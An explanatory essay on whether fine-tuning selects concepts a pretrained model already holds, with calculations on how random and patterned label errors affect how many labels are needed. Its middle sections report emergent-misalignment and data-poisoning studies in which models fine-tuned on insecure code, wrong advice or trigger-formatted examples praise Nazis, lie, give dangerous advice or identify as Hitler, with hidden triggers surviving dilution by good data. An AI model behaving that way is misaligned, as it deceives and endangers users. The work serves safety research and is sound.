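# Clean labels or more labels when training selects a concept the model already has

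## What it means for labels to select a concept

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well across a huge collection of books, code and web pages. In fine-tuning, they adjust the parameters further on a far smaller set of examples of the behavior they want. Often a person has reviewed each example and given it a label, such as "true" or "false". Labels cost money and people get some of them wrong, so developers have to decide how many to buy and how much to spend on making each one accurate. The best choice may depend on whether the labels have to teach the model a new concept or only select one it already represents.

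Suppose a developer wants a model to sort true answers from false ones and hires a few people to label 200 answers. The labelers are careful but share some misconceptions, such as that humans use only a tenth of their brains and that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Ten of the answers involve beliefs like these, and the labelers mark all ten wrongly. The concept the developer wants, "true", then fits 190 of the labels, while "what these people believe" fits all 200, so the labels favor the second concept. A pretrained model plausibly represents both, since predicting text well takes some grasp of the facts and of what people tend to say about them.

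A latent concept is a distinction that a pretrained model represents before anyone supplies labels for it. Selection is training that makes the model act on a latent concept. The target concept is the one the labelers want the model to use, which here is "true". A rival concept is any other concept that fits most or all of the same labels. One kind of rival is the rater concept, "what the labeler would say", which here is "what these people believe". It fits the labelers' mistakes as well as their correct labels.

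The rater concept comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera there will show. People then train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter could translate what the system represents about the room into an answer (direct translation), or work out what a person watching the video would conclude (human simulation). Where people label correctly, both methods give the same answers, so which one the reporter learns depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to favor one solution over another that fits equally well. Once a person makes a labeling mistake, only human simulation fits every label.

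### Evidence that the concept is already there

Researchers commonly look for a latent concept in two ways that leave the model unchanged. They can train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. Or they can use few-shot prompting, where they put a few solved examples in the model's input and have it answer the next case. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried both on language tasks with correct labels. For their largest models, prompts with five examples were competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. Linear probes averaged 72% accuracy and fine-tuning 82%, so a simple classifier could get much, but not all, of what the tasks required from the activations.

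A model can also represent both the truth and a person's beliefs about it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could usually still read the correct answer from the activations. On a standard measure of how well a score separates true from false, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. Because the researchers trained Bob's errors into the models, the experiment shows that the two concepts can be separated, but not how sharply an ordinary pretrained model separates them.

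A probe's success also doesn't establish which concept it has found. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) lists the known confounds. A probe for truth may respond to how common a belief is, or to what a person mentioned in the text would think. Earlier probes for truthfulness also correlated with sentence length and word frequency. These are all rival concepts, and some have nothing to do with the labelers' opinions.

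### Teaching and selecting

If fine-tuning teaches the model a concept, the number of labels it needs should grow with the amount there is to learn. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) models this as a coupon collector's problem. A task has *n* separate parts, each example shows one part at random, and the model generalizes only after training has covered them all. The expected number of examples is *n* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*), which grows roughly as *n* log *n*. A task with 100 parts needs about 519 examples on average, because the last few missing parts take many examples to appear.

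Selection depends instead on how many candidates the labels have to rule out. In another of their models, a learner starts with *m* equally likely rules and sees one example that only a single rule fits. Its uncertainty about the rule drops from log *m* bits to zero, even though a true-or-false label can itself carry at most one bit. They illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One worked example shows which kind of answer the task calls for. Even when each correct label rules out only half of the remaining candidates, ten labels cut 1,024 candidates down to one.

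Donoway and colleagues offer these models as illustrations and do not claim that neural networks learn this way. The arithmetic also assumes that the labels are correct and that the rules disagree about the examples. Of the marks on the 200 answers, 190 don't help separate "true" from "what these people believe", because the two concepts agree on those answers. Only the other ten answers could separate them, and the labelers got those ten wrong.

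In experiments on tasks from arithmetic to instruction following, *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance, in many cases only a few bits from a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains its good results from 1,000 reasoning examples by referring to the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining.

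The line between teaching and selecting is probably not sharp. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning on the identifier codes of terms in a medical vocabulary. Even in this task, which looks like pure rote learning, the strongest predictor of how fast a model learned a code was whether the pretrained model already associated it, weakly and unreliably, with its term. A model's score before fine-tuning does not show which case applies because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, a latent ability and an absent one can look the same at that stage.

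### Random errors and patterned errors

A random error is a wrong label that can't be predicted from the example. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which concerns toxicity labels for online comments, lists misclicks and carelessness, and notes that a rater may judge the same borderline comment differently at different times. A patterned error is a wrong label that can be predicted from the example, so a model can learn to reproduce it. The labelers' ten mistakes about brains and the Great Wall are patterned errors. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) uses the older terms "noise" and "bias", where bias means an error that leans in one direction. A patterned error doesn't have to lean in one direction, as long as it can be predicted from the example.

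Suppose the labelers also misclick on eight of the other 190 answers. "True" now fits 182 labels and "what these people believe" fits 192. The misclicks lower both scores by eight, so the rater concept still leads by ten. This is the main reason for separating the two kinds of error. An error rate of 9% counts all 18 errors, though only the ten patterned ones favor the rater concept.

Sorting real errors into the two kinds is harder than defining the kinds. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* acknowledges that random mistakes are easy to model but not easy to distinguish from other sources of disagreement. Which kind an error belongs to also depends on the learner. If tired labelers mark long answers "true" without checking them, the mistakes look random to anyone who ignores length, but a model that represents length can reproduce them.

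### Accurate, consistent, curated

People often call a set of labels "clean" or "high-quality" without saying which of several properties they mean. One is accuracy, the share of labels that match the target concept. Another is consistency, which is how much labelers agree with one another, or how much one labeler agrees with their own earlier judgments. Researchers commonly report consistency as Cohen's kappa, a score that is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree on everything.

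Equally accurate pairs of labelers can have different agreement scores, as the 200 answers show. If half of the answers are true and two labelers with the same misconceptions mark all of them independently, this time without misclicks, their marks are identical and kappa is 1. Both are wrong on the ten answers that touch on their misconceptions, so each is 95% accurate. Two labelers who have no misconceptions but misclick at random on 5% of the answers are also each 95% accurate, but they agree on only about 181 of the 200 answers, which gives a kappa of 0.81. The first pair has a much higher kappa, although a majority vote with a third labeler would remove most of the second pair's errors and none of the first pair's.

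In an example from education research, Thomas and colleagues describe how annotators can reach high agreement and still miss every student who is quietly absorbed, if their codebook counts only raised hands as "student engagement". The problem there is the instructions, but it can also be how annotators read them. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) warns that annotators may agree on an interpretation of the guidelines that the guidelines' author never intended.

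Curation is broader than either property and means choosing and editing examples for correctness, consistency, coverage or style. The developer in the example could drop ambiguous answers, make sure that medicine and history are both represented, and rewrite everything in one format without correcting any labels. So when a small curated set beats a large raw one in an experiment, the reasons may be unrelated to label errors. Format alone can produce an early gain. Donoway and colleagues note that a model quickly learns the required answer format, and that this can be mistaken for progress on the task itself.

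### Supervisor and student

To study label errors under controlled conditions, Burns and colleagues used a small model to produce labels whose mistakes they could measure. They fine-tuned this model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on these weak labels, meaning cheap labels of limited accuracy. To estimate the larger model's ceiling, they fine-tuned a second copy of it on correct labels. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor, which happened in nearly every setting they tried.

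Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student on weak labels − supervisor) / (student on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student on weak labels 75%, and the student on correct labels 80%, then PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. The weak labels have produced three quarters of the improvement over the supervisor that correct labels would have produced. A student that copied all of its supervisor's judgments would score 60% and have a PGR of 0. When the gap between the supervisor and the student on correct labels is small, small changes in accuracy have a large effect on PGR. If the supervisor were 78% accurate instead, a change of one percentage point in the accuracy of the student on weak labels would change PGR by 0.5.

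A small model is an imperfect substitute for a human labeler. Burns and colleagues caution that models pretrained on human writing will probably represent human judgments well, including the errors, but that their student models may not have already represented a smaller model's mistakes. The rater concept may therefore compete less strongly in these experiments than it would with human labelers.

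### The question

A developer can trade the number of labels against their quality. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) study this trade-off. Earlier work, including that of Burns and colleagues, had not asked when to spend part of a budget on fewer but better labels. For selection, the question is when a smaller set of labels with fewer errors selects a fixed target concept better than a larger set with more errors.

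"Better" has to mean more accurate on new examples, judged against the target concept. If the developer tests the model on fresh marks from the same labelers, with misconceptions as common as before, a model that uses the rater concept will score 100% and one that uses "true" will score 95%. Reidsma and Carletta describe this problem for hand-coded data in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. Learning algorithms can tolerate a good deal of disagreement among coders if it looks like random noise, but they learn patterned disagreement along with the real patterns, and measured performance then overstates actual performance.

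The tolerable error rate also depends on the size of the set. Christiano and colleagues observe that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, then any error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable, because the set will probably contain no errors. By the same reasoning, if a concept needs only 100 labels, the error rate can be a hundred times higher.

John Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* goes further and suggests that some imprecision could help. Wentworth thinks a pretrained model may well represent human values already, so the hard part is pointing to them. The labels would have to carry enough information to indicate the target but too little to reveal the process that generated them. In the running example, a random 20 of the 200 marks would contain about one patterned error, and a training procedure with a mild bias toward "true" might not fit it. The procedure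 would be more likely to fit a hundred such errors in a set of 2,000. Wentworth offers no experiment for this and acknowledges that labels meeting both conditions may not exist.

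## How few examples change a model's behavior, for good or ill

If fine-tuning mostly selects behavior that a pretrained model can already produce, a small set of examples should be enough to change how the model acts. The best-known evidence is LIMA, a chat model that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made by fine-tuning a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompts and responses. They took 750 of these examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

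To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. They suggested that a model gets almost all of its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with users. They compared LIMA with the April 2023 versions of five other systems on 300 new prompts. Crowd workers saw two responses to each prompt and picked the better one or called it a tie. LIMA won or tied 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003. It also tended to beat Alpaca, a version of the same pretrained model fine-tuned on 52 times as many examples.

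"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" varied the training data for a smaller model and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its responses from 1 to 6. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve the grade, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised it by half a point. In a separate test on LIMA itself, adding 30 conversations to fine-tuning data that had contained none raised the share of excellent replies in multi-turn chats from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations seem far too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so the training appears to have selected an ability the model already had.

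### Style levels off before skill does

Human preference is a risky measure here, because people may like the style of a wrong answer. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 math problems with worked solutions. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, the LIMA copy got 15% right and the math copy 47%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses, it chose the LIMA copy's 84% of the time and the math copy's less than 1% of the time.

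Raghavendra and colleagues object to the hypothesis mainly because performance on many tasks keeps improving with more data. They fine-tuned models from three families on math, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions, increasing the number of examples to 10,000 or more. Scores rose roughly as a power law, in proportion to *D*^(1/*b*), where *D* is the number of examples and *b* depends on the model and task. If *b* were 4, doubling the score would take 16 times as many examples. Formatting mistakes had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

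The model may have had the skill all along and needed many examples to bring it out. The rising curves don't rule this out, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow that fine-tuning may help a model apply its reasoning rather than give it new reasoning. For a developer buying labels, this distinction matters less than how much accuracy improves with more examples. A hundred examples may be enough to select a format, but on these tasks accuracy rises a lot further with more.

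### Measuring an adaptation in bytes

Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "capabilities". In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with the length of a computer program. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

*C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least *δ* on task *T* when it can use the model's weights *θ*

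The hypothesis then becomes that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built short ones and used their lengths as upper bounds on the minimum. Some programs put a compressed prompt in front of each question. Others stored compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, or stored a small set of additional weights. A program's length includes the script and everything stored in it, but not the model or standard software libraries.

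The experiments adapted three open models to GSM8K math problems, English-to-French translation, and instruction following. Before adaptation, the models solved between 3% and 30% of the math problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to bring the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72%. Bringing it to 78% took a program of about 151 kilobytes, which is about 275 times as large.

This is also the basis of their reply to Raghavendra and colleagues. The restated hypothesis includes a target score, so it allows performance to keep improving after a few examples, and a very high target may take any amount of information to reach. Even their largest programs did not improve much on 78%. The two results are compatible if most of the gain takes little information and the rest takes a lot.

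Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program and leave out the procedure that found it, so a short program doesn't mean that few labels were enough. A developer could use 100,000 labels to find a set of weights that fits into 151 kilobytes. The measure supports the premise that adaptation adds little information to a pretrained model, but it doesn't show how many labels are needed to find that information, or how good they must be.

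### Training-set size in 1,449 automated experiments

A larger body of evidence on the number of examples comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented ways to fine-tune small open models. Each agent worked on one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. A method's score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that it closed, averaged over several benchmarks.

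Chen and colleagues could determine the training-set size for 1,449 of the 1,601 methods. The median ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. For each failure, they sorted the methods into ten groups by score and compared the groups' average training-set sizes. Size and score were almost uncorrelated for seven of the ten failures, with rank correlations between −0.12 and +0.11. Only power seeking showed a clear increase, from an average of 286 examples in the lowest-scoring group to 530 in the highest. Hallucination had a strong rank correlation, but the average sizes in its top and bottom groups differed by only about 4%. Reward hacking had a moderate rank correlation, based on only 34 methods.

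They stress that this is observational. The better methods also differed in their training objective, filtering and settings, so adding data to a fixed method might still help. A restricted experiment on sycophancy suggests how much these other differences can matter. With ordinary fine-tuning, the agents closed at most 6% of the gap, whatever data they used. When they could also train the model to stay close to the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, they closed 19%, and with no restrictions they closed 26%. Each condition was run only once, on one failure. The 30-minute limit also kept training sets small, so the comparison is weak evidence about sets of 100,000 examples.

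In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Published training pipelines for open models have used hundreds of thousands of human or machine preference judgments, or more. But the early version had already received some alignment-relevant training, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Sonnet 5 also tried more than 50 solutions and saw how each one scored, so, as with the 151-kilobyte program, the size of the final set doesn't include the information used to find it.

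### What curation changes besides correctness

The idea that small curated training sets can match or beat large ones remains popular. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, call it a recurring empirical finding and cite LIMA in support. Curation involves more than choosing correct examples, so these results may have little to do with label errors.

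Any part of LIMA's filter for Stack Exchange answers could have produced the half-point gain. Zhou and colleagues kept only top answers with at least ten net votes, which probably removed some wrong ones. They also dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. In addition, ChatGPT graded helpfulness rather than accuracy, and a language model acting as judge can strongly prefer the style of a less accurate model, as the math comparison showed.

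Diversity is also a confound. Zhou and colleagues found that varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than wikiHow's uniform "how to" questions, although they considered the answers in both sets excellent. Difficulty may be another confound, and Shen and colleagues point to methods that select examples by how hard they are to learn from. About 55% of the automated researchers' methods used matched pairs, which are nearly identical examples that differ in only one respect, such as whether the user applies pressure. Matched pairs supply more cases where rival concepts imply different labels, which could make a small set more effective without lowering its error rate.

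A direct test would keep the prompts, the number of examples and the style fixed and change only whether the answers are correct. Some of the closest experiments were designed to study the damage that wrong answers do.

### Mixing wrong answers into the training set

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads to much broader and often worse behavior.

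Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment with wrong advice. They had a model write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The training sets therefore had the same questions and the same number of examples, but they differed slightly in style because the subtly wrong answers contained more technical detail. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not after training on the correct ones.

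Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in sets of 6,000 training examples. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75% and was mild. They warn that these are not safe limits, because earlier work on data poisoning changed models' behavior with much smaller shares.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment with more proportions of correct answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples from coding, finance, health or law, in which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers were correct. They used both obviously and subtly wrong answers, except in coding, where they used only obviously wrong answers. A language model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to general questions on a scale from harmless to evil. The table shows the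 share of answers in the two worst categories.

| Wrong answers in training | Finance, obvious | Finance, subtle | Law, obvious | Law, subtle | Code, obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table leaves out health because Ouyang and colleagues repeat the finance figures in place of the health figures. This prevents a direct comparison with the 25% threshold that Wang and colleagues found for health advice. The two groups also used different data and graders, so the thresholds probably depend heavily on the setup.

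Answers within each field got worse at a smaller share of wrong training answers than answers to general questions did. When half of the finance training answers were obviously wrong, about 10% of the model's own finance answers were dangerous, but none of its answers to general questions fell into the worst categories. Since 10% is far below half, GPT-4o seems to have leaned toward correct answers even when the training set contained as many wrong ones. One would expect this if it already represented the difference between correct and wrong answers and favored the correct ones.

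Ouyang and colleagues' detailed results don't support their conclusion that even 10% of wrong data causes a dramatic drop in performance and safety. With 10% wrong answers in the training data, 3% of the coding answers were poor or dangerous, compared with 4% for the original GPT-4o, and the finance, health and law models gave no dangerous answers. The share of excellent answers did fall, in finance from 89% to 16% with obvious errors. But they didn't compare these models with one fine-tuned only on correct answers, so the fall may have come from fine-tuning on plainer answers and not from the errors.

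### How wrong answers select a character

Oddly, training a model on bad advice about cars can make it recommend robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues explain this by personas that the model learns to represent in pretraining. Internet text includes plenty of speech by malicious and sarcastic people, and to predict it, a model needs some representation of how they talk. When a training set contains many harmful answers, making one of these personas more active raises the probability of all those answers at once. The persona also has views on money, politics and human beings, so the model starts expressing those too.

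Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features. In pretraining text, one feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from those of the misaligned models made them behave better. Misalignment also emerged with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers but gives it no examples to copy. They say this suggests that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

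Wrong answers in a training set have more effect when they all fit the same character. Suppose a helpful character gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and a malicious one does so 90% of the time. Each harmful answer in the training set is then 90 times as likely under the malicious character, and each good answer is 9.9 times as likely under the helpful one. The evidence for the two characters balances when about 34% of the answers are harmful. A real model starts out favoring the helpful character and can blend the two, so 34% is not a prediction of the actual threshold. The calculation also assumes that the wrong answers all point to the same character. If some were reckless, some overcautious and some garbled, no single character would explain them all, and their effects would accumulate less.

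The same answers can also suggest different characters, depending on the requests. Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions. A helpful assistant might well write vulnerable code for a teacher, so the examples no longer suggested a malicious one.

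A few examples can make a model misaligned even when no individual answer is wrong. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues describe, the training data combined about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 that gave harmless personal details matching Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favorite composer. When a prompt had the same unusual formatting as the 90 examples, the model often identified as Hitler and became broadly misaligned. Checking each answer for correctness would not have caught this, because the problem was what the answers had in common.

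Wang and colleagues prompted a model to write the wrong answers they trained on, so the errors are more consistent with one another than a labeler's mistakes usually would be. Misclicks on true-or-false questions are much less likely to lead training to select a malicious character. A more plausible real-world case is a set of labels that all flatter the user, or all excuse one kind of shortcut.

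### Good data can hide bad data

Diluting a few bad examples with many good ones may not remove their effect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training set. But when they asked it to format its answers as a Python string, 22% were misaligned after training on 20% insecure code, and 25% after training on 90%. Some misalignment appeared with as little as 5% insecure code.

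The same pattern appeared with recipes, in which only the fish dishes contained poison. After training on a set with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

Dilution fails here because the good examples don't contradict the bad ones. Every recipe fits the concept "behave well in general, but badly around fish". The non-fish recipes also fit "always behave well", so adding more of them doesn't help, just as with the 190 undisputed answers in the earlier example. The poisoned recipes are patterned errors, since whether a recipe is poisoned depends on the dish. In the mixes that Wang and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues used, good and bad answers addressed similar questions, so the good ones could contradict the bad.

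Other work also finds that unrelated good data has a limited effect. In one experiment in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model trained on medical data gave misaligned answers to 22.8% of prompts containing a trigger when the training set had no benign data, and to 19.2% when half of it was benign. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.5%. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing in unrelated chat data reduced misalignment slightly in some cases but did not remove it.

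A clean result on a standard test is therefore weak evidence that the training set had too little bad data to change the model. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was substantially more active when just 5% of the training answers were wrong, although the model's misalignment score was still zero.

### Reversing the change

Good data seems to work better when it comes last. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples brought its misalignment score close to zero. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, even though the original bad data had nothing to do with health. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviors did not return fully to their original levels. The model retrained on health advice also remained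 more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had changed the model's general character more than its habit of writing insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the exercise with up to 10,000 helpful conversations and again checked for hidden effects. When the prompt requested a Python string, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the request. This is far below the 22% or more that remained when they mixed similar data into a single set. The difference fits Wang and colleagues' advice that developers put the most effort into checking data near the end of training.

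Good behavior can fade in the same way. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. The documents contained about 27 times as much text to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show that documents are the better format. After 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction tuning, none about animals, the advantage disappeared.

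## How many labels selection needs: a calculation

A few dozen examples can change a model's behavior. To estimate roughly how that number depends on label errors, we can replace the model with an idealized Bayesian learner. The learner assigns a probability to each concept in a fixed list and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every label. Nobody trains a language model this way, so the figures below are an illustration, not a forecast for any real system.

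### The evidence in one label

Suppose the learner must choose between "true" and an unrelated concept, such as "sounds like a textbook". The two concepts differ on a fraction *d* of answers. The labelers know the truth but misclick at random at a rate *e*, and the learner knows *e*.

A label on an answer where the concepts agree is equally likely under both, so it carries no evidence. Where they disagree, a correct label has probability 1 − *e* under "true" and *e* under the rival, and it multiplies the odds for "true" by (1 − *e*)/*e*. With 5% misclicks, that is a factor of 19. A misclick on such an answer divides the odds by 19. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the average gain per label in the log-odds for "true" is

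*d* × (1 − 2*e*) × ln((1 − *e*)/*e*)

The factor 1 − 2*e* is the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones.

Odds of 1,000:1 correspond to log-odds of about 6.91. If the learner starts with even odds and *d* is 0.1, reaching 1,000:1 takes about 26 labels at a 5% error rate, because each label adds 0.265 to the log-odds on average. It takes about 83 labels at a 20% error rate and 852 at 40%.

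These figures are averages, so a particular set of labels may fall short. A random set of 26 labels contains, on average, 2.6 answers on which the concepts disagree, and about 6% of such sets contain none. At a 5% error rate, about 43% of sets of 26 would bring the odds to 1,000:1. For a 95% chance of reaching those odds, the developer needs a little over 70 labels.

Having 1,000 equally plausible rivals instead of one only doubles the average number of labels needed, because the learner then needs odds of about a million to one against each rival.

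### The classical cost of random errors

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) reached a similar result for a learner that doesn't use probabilities. It picks whichever of *N* rules disagrees with the fewest labels. The correct rule disagrees with a label only when the label is wrong, so its disagreement rate is *e*. A rule that is wrong on a fraction *d* of the inputs has a disagreement rate of *e* + *d*(1 − 2*e*). With *d* = 0.1, the gap is nine percentage points when 5% of the labels are wrong and two when 40% are.

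Telling two rates apart takes a number of examples that grows with one over the square of the gap, which is where the classical factor of 1/(1 − 2*e*)² comes from. In the form that Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives, the sufficient number of labels is proportional to

ln(*N*/*δ*) / (*ε*² (1 − 2*e*)²)

where *ε* is the error that the developer will tolerate in the chosen rule and *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure. Angluin and Laird mention a sharper bound with *ε* in place of *ε*². The factor for random errors is not just a weakness of the method. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same 1/(1 − 2*e*)², even for learners that can use quantum examples.

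The Bayesian calculation closely matches the classical one when errors are common. Near 50% errors, ln((1 − *e*)/*e*) is approximately 2(1 − 2*e*), so the gain per label becomes 2*d*(1 − 2*e*)². Raising the error rate from 20% to 40% multiplies the number of labels needed by 9 in the classical calculation and by about 10 in the Bayesian one. Raising it from 5% to 40% multiplies the number by 20 and 33, respectively. The results differ because the Bayesian learner takes the error rate into account, so when errors are rare it can treat a single contradiction as strong evidence.

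Random errors therefore increase the number of labels needed to select a concept, but they don't change which concept is selected. Diochnos explains that they preserve the expected ordering of the rules, so the best rule still has the lowest expected disagreement rate. This holds at any error rate below one half, though the number of labels needed grows without limit as the rate approaches one half.

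### The crossover point

Now suppose the labelers share misconceptions, so that their labels follow the rater concept, "what these people believe", which differs from "true" on a fraction *s* of the answers. They still misclick at rate *e*. The learner starts out strongly favoring "true", at 1,000:1. Each label on a disputed answer now tends to favor the rater concept, and the average gain per label has the same form as before, with *s* in place of *d*. The rater concept overtakes "true" after about

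*N*\* = ln(prior odds for "true") / (*s* × (1 − 2*e*) × ln((1 − *e*)/*e*))

labels. With *s* = 0.05 and 5% misclicks, this crossover comes at about 52 labels. Cutting *s* to 0.005 moves it to about 520. Past the crossover, every additional batch of labels makes the learner more confident in the wrong concept.

The earlier example of 200 answers is far past it. Each of the ten shared mistakes multiplies the odds for the rater concept by 19, which together turns a prior of 1,000:1 for "true" into odds of about six billion to one against it. With a random 20 of those answers containing only one shared mistake, "true" would still lead by about 53:1. This quantifies Wentworth's suggestion that labels can carry too much information about the process that generated them.

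The learner's assumed error rate of 5% may be too strict for "true", since 9.5% of the labels contradict that concept. Using 9.5% for "true" and 5% for the rater concept only delays the crossover to about 60 labels.

Angluin and Laird give an even smaller example of the problem. There are two kinds of input, and the correct label for both is "positive". One kind makes up 10% of the data and gets a wrong label 60% of the time. The other makes up 90% and gets a wrong label 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but a rule that labels the rarer kind negative disagrees with only 47.2%. The wrong rule fits best, even though the overall error rate is below one half, because the labels are wrong more often than right on one recognizable kind of input.

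An adversary who chooses the errors can do more damage than shared misconceptions. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts random errors with adversarial ones. With random errors at a rate below one half, many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any accuracy short of perfect. In the adversarial models the paper studies, the share of corrupted examples essentially sets a minimum for the learner's error rate, however many examples it gets.

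### Why removing misclicks can backfire

Both counts have (1 − 2*e*) × ln((1 − *e*)/*e*) in the denominator, so random errors multiply them by the same factor. The table gives the average number of labels needed to reach odds of 1,000:1 against the unrelated rival, starting from even odds, and the number after which the rater concept overtakes "true".

| Misclicks | Unrelated rival ruled out (*d* = 0.1) | Rater concept overtakes (*s* = 0.05) | Rater concept overtakes (*s* = 0.005) |
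|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 52 | 521 |
| 20% | 83 | 166 | 1,661 |
| 40% | 852 | 1,704 | 17,037 |

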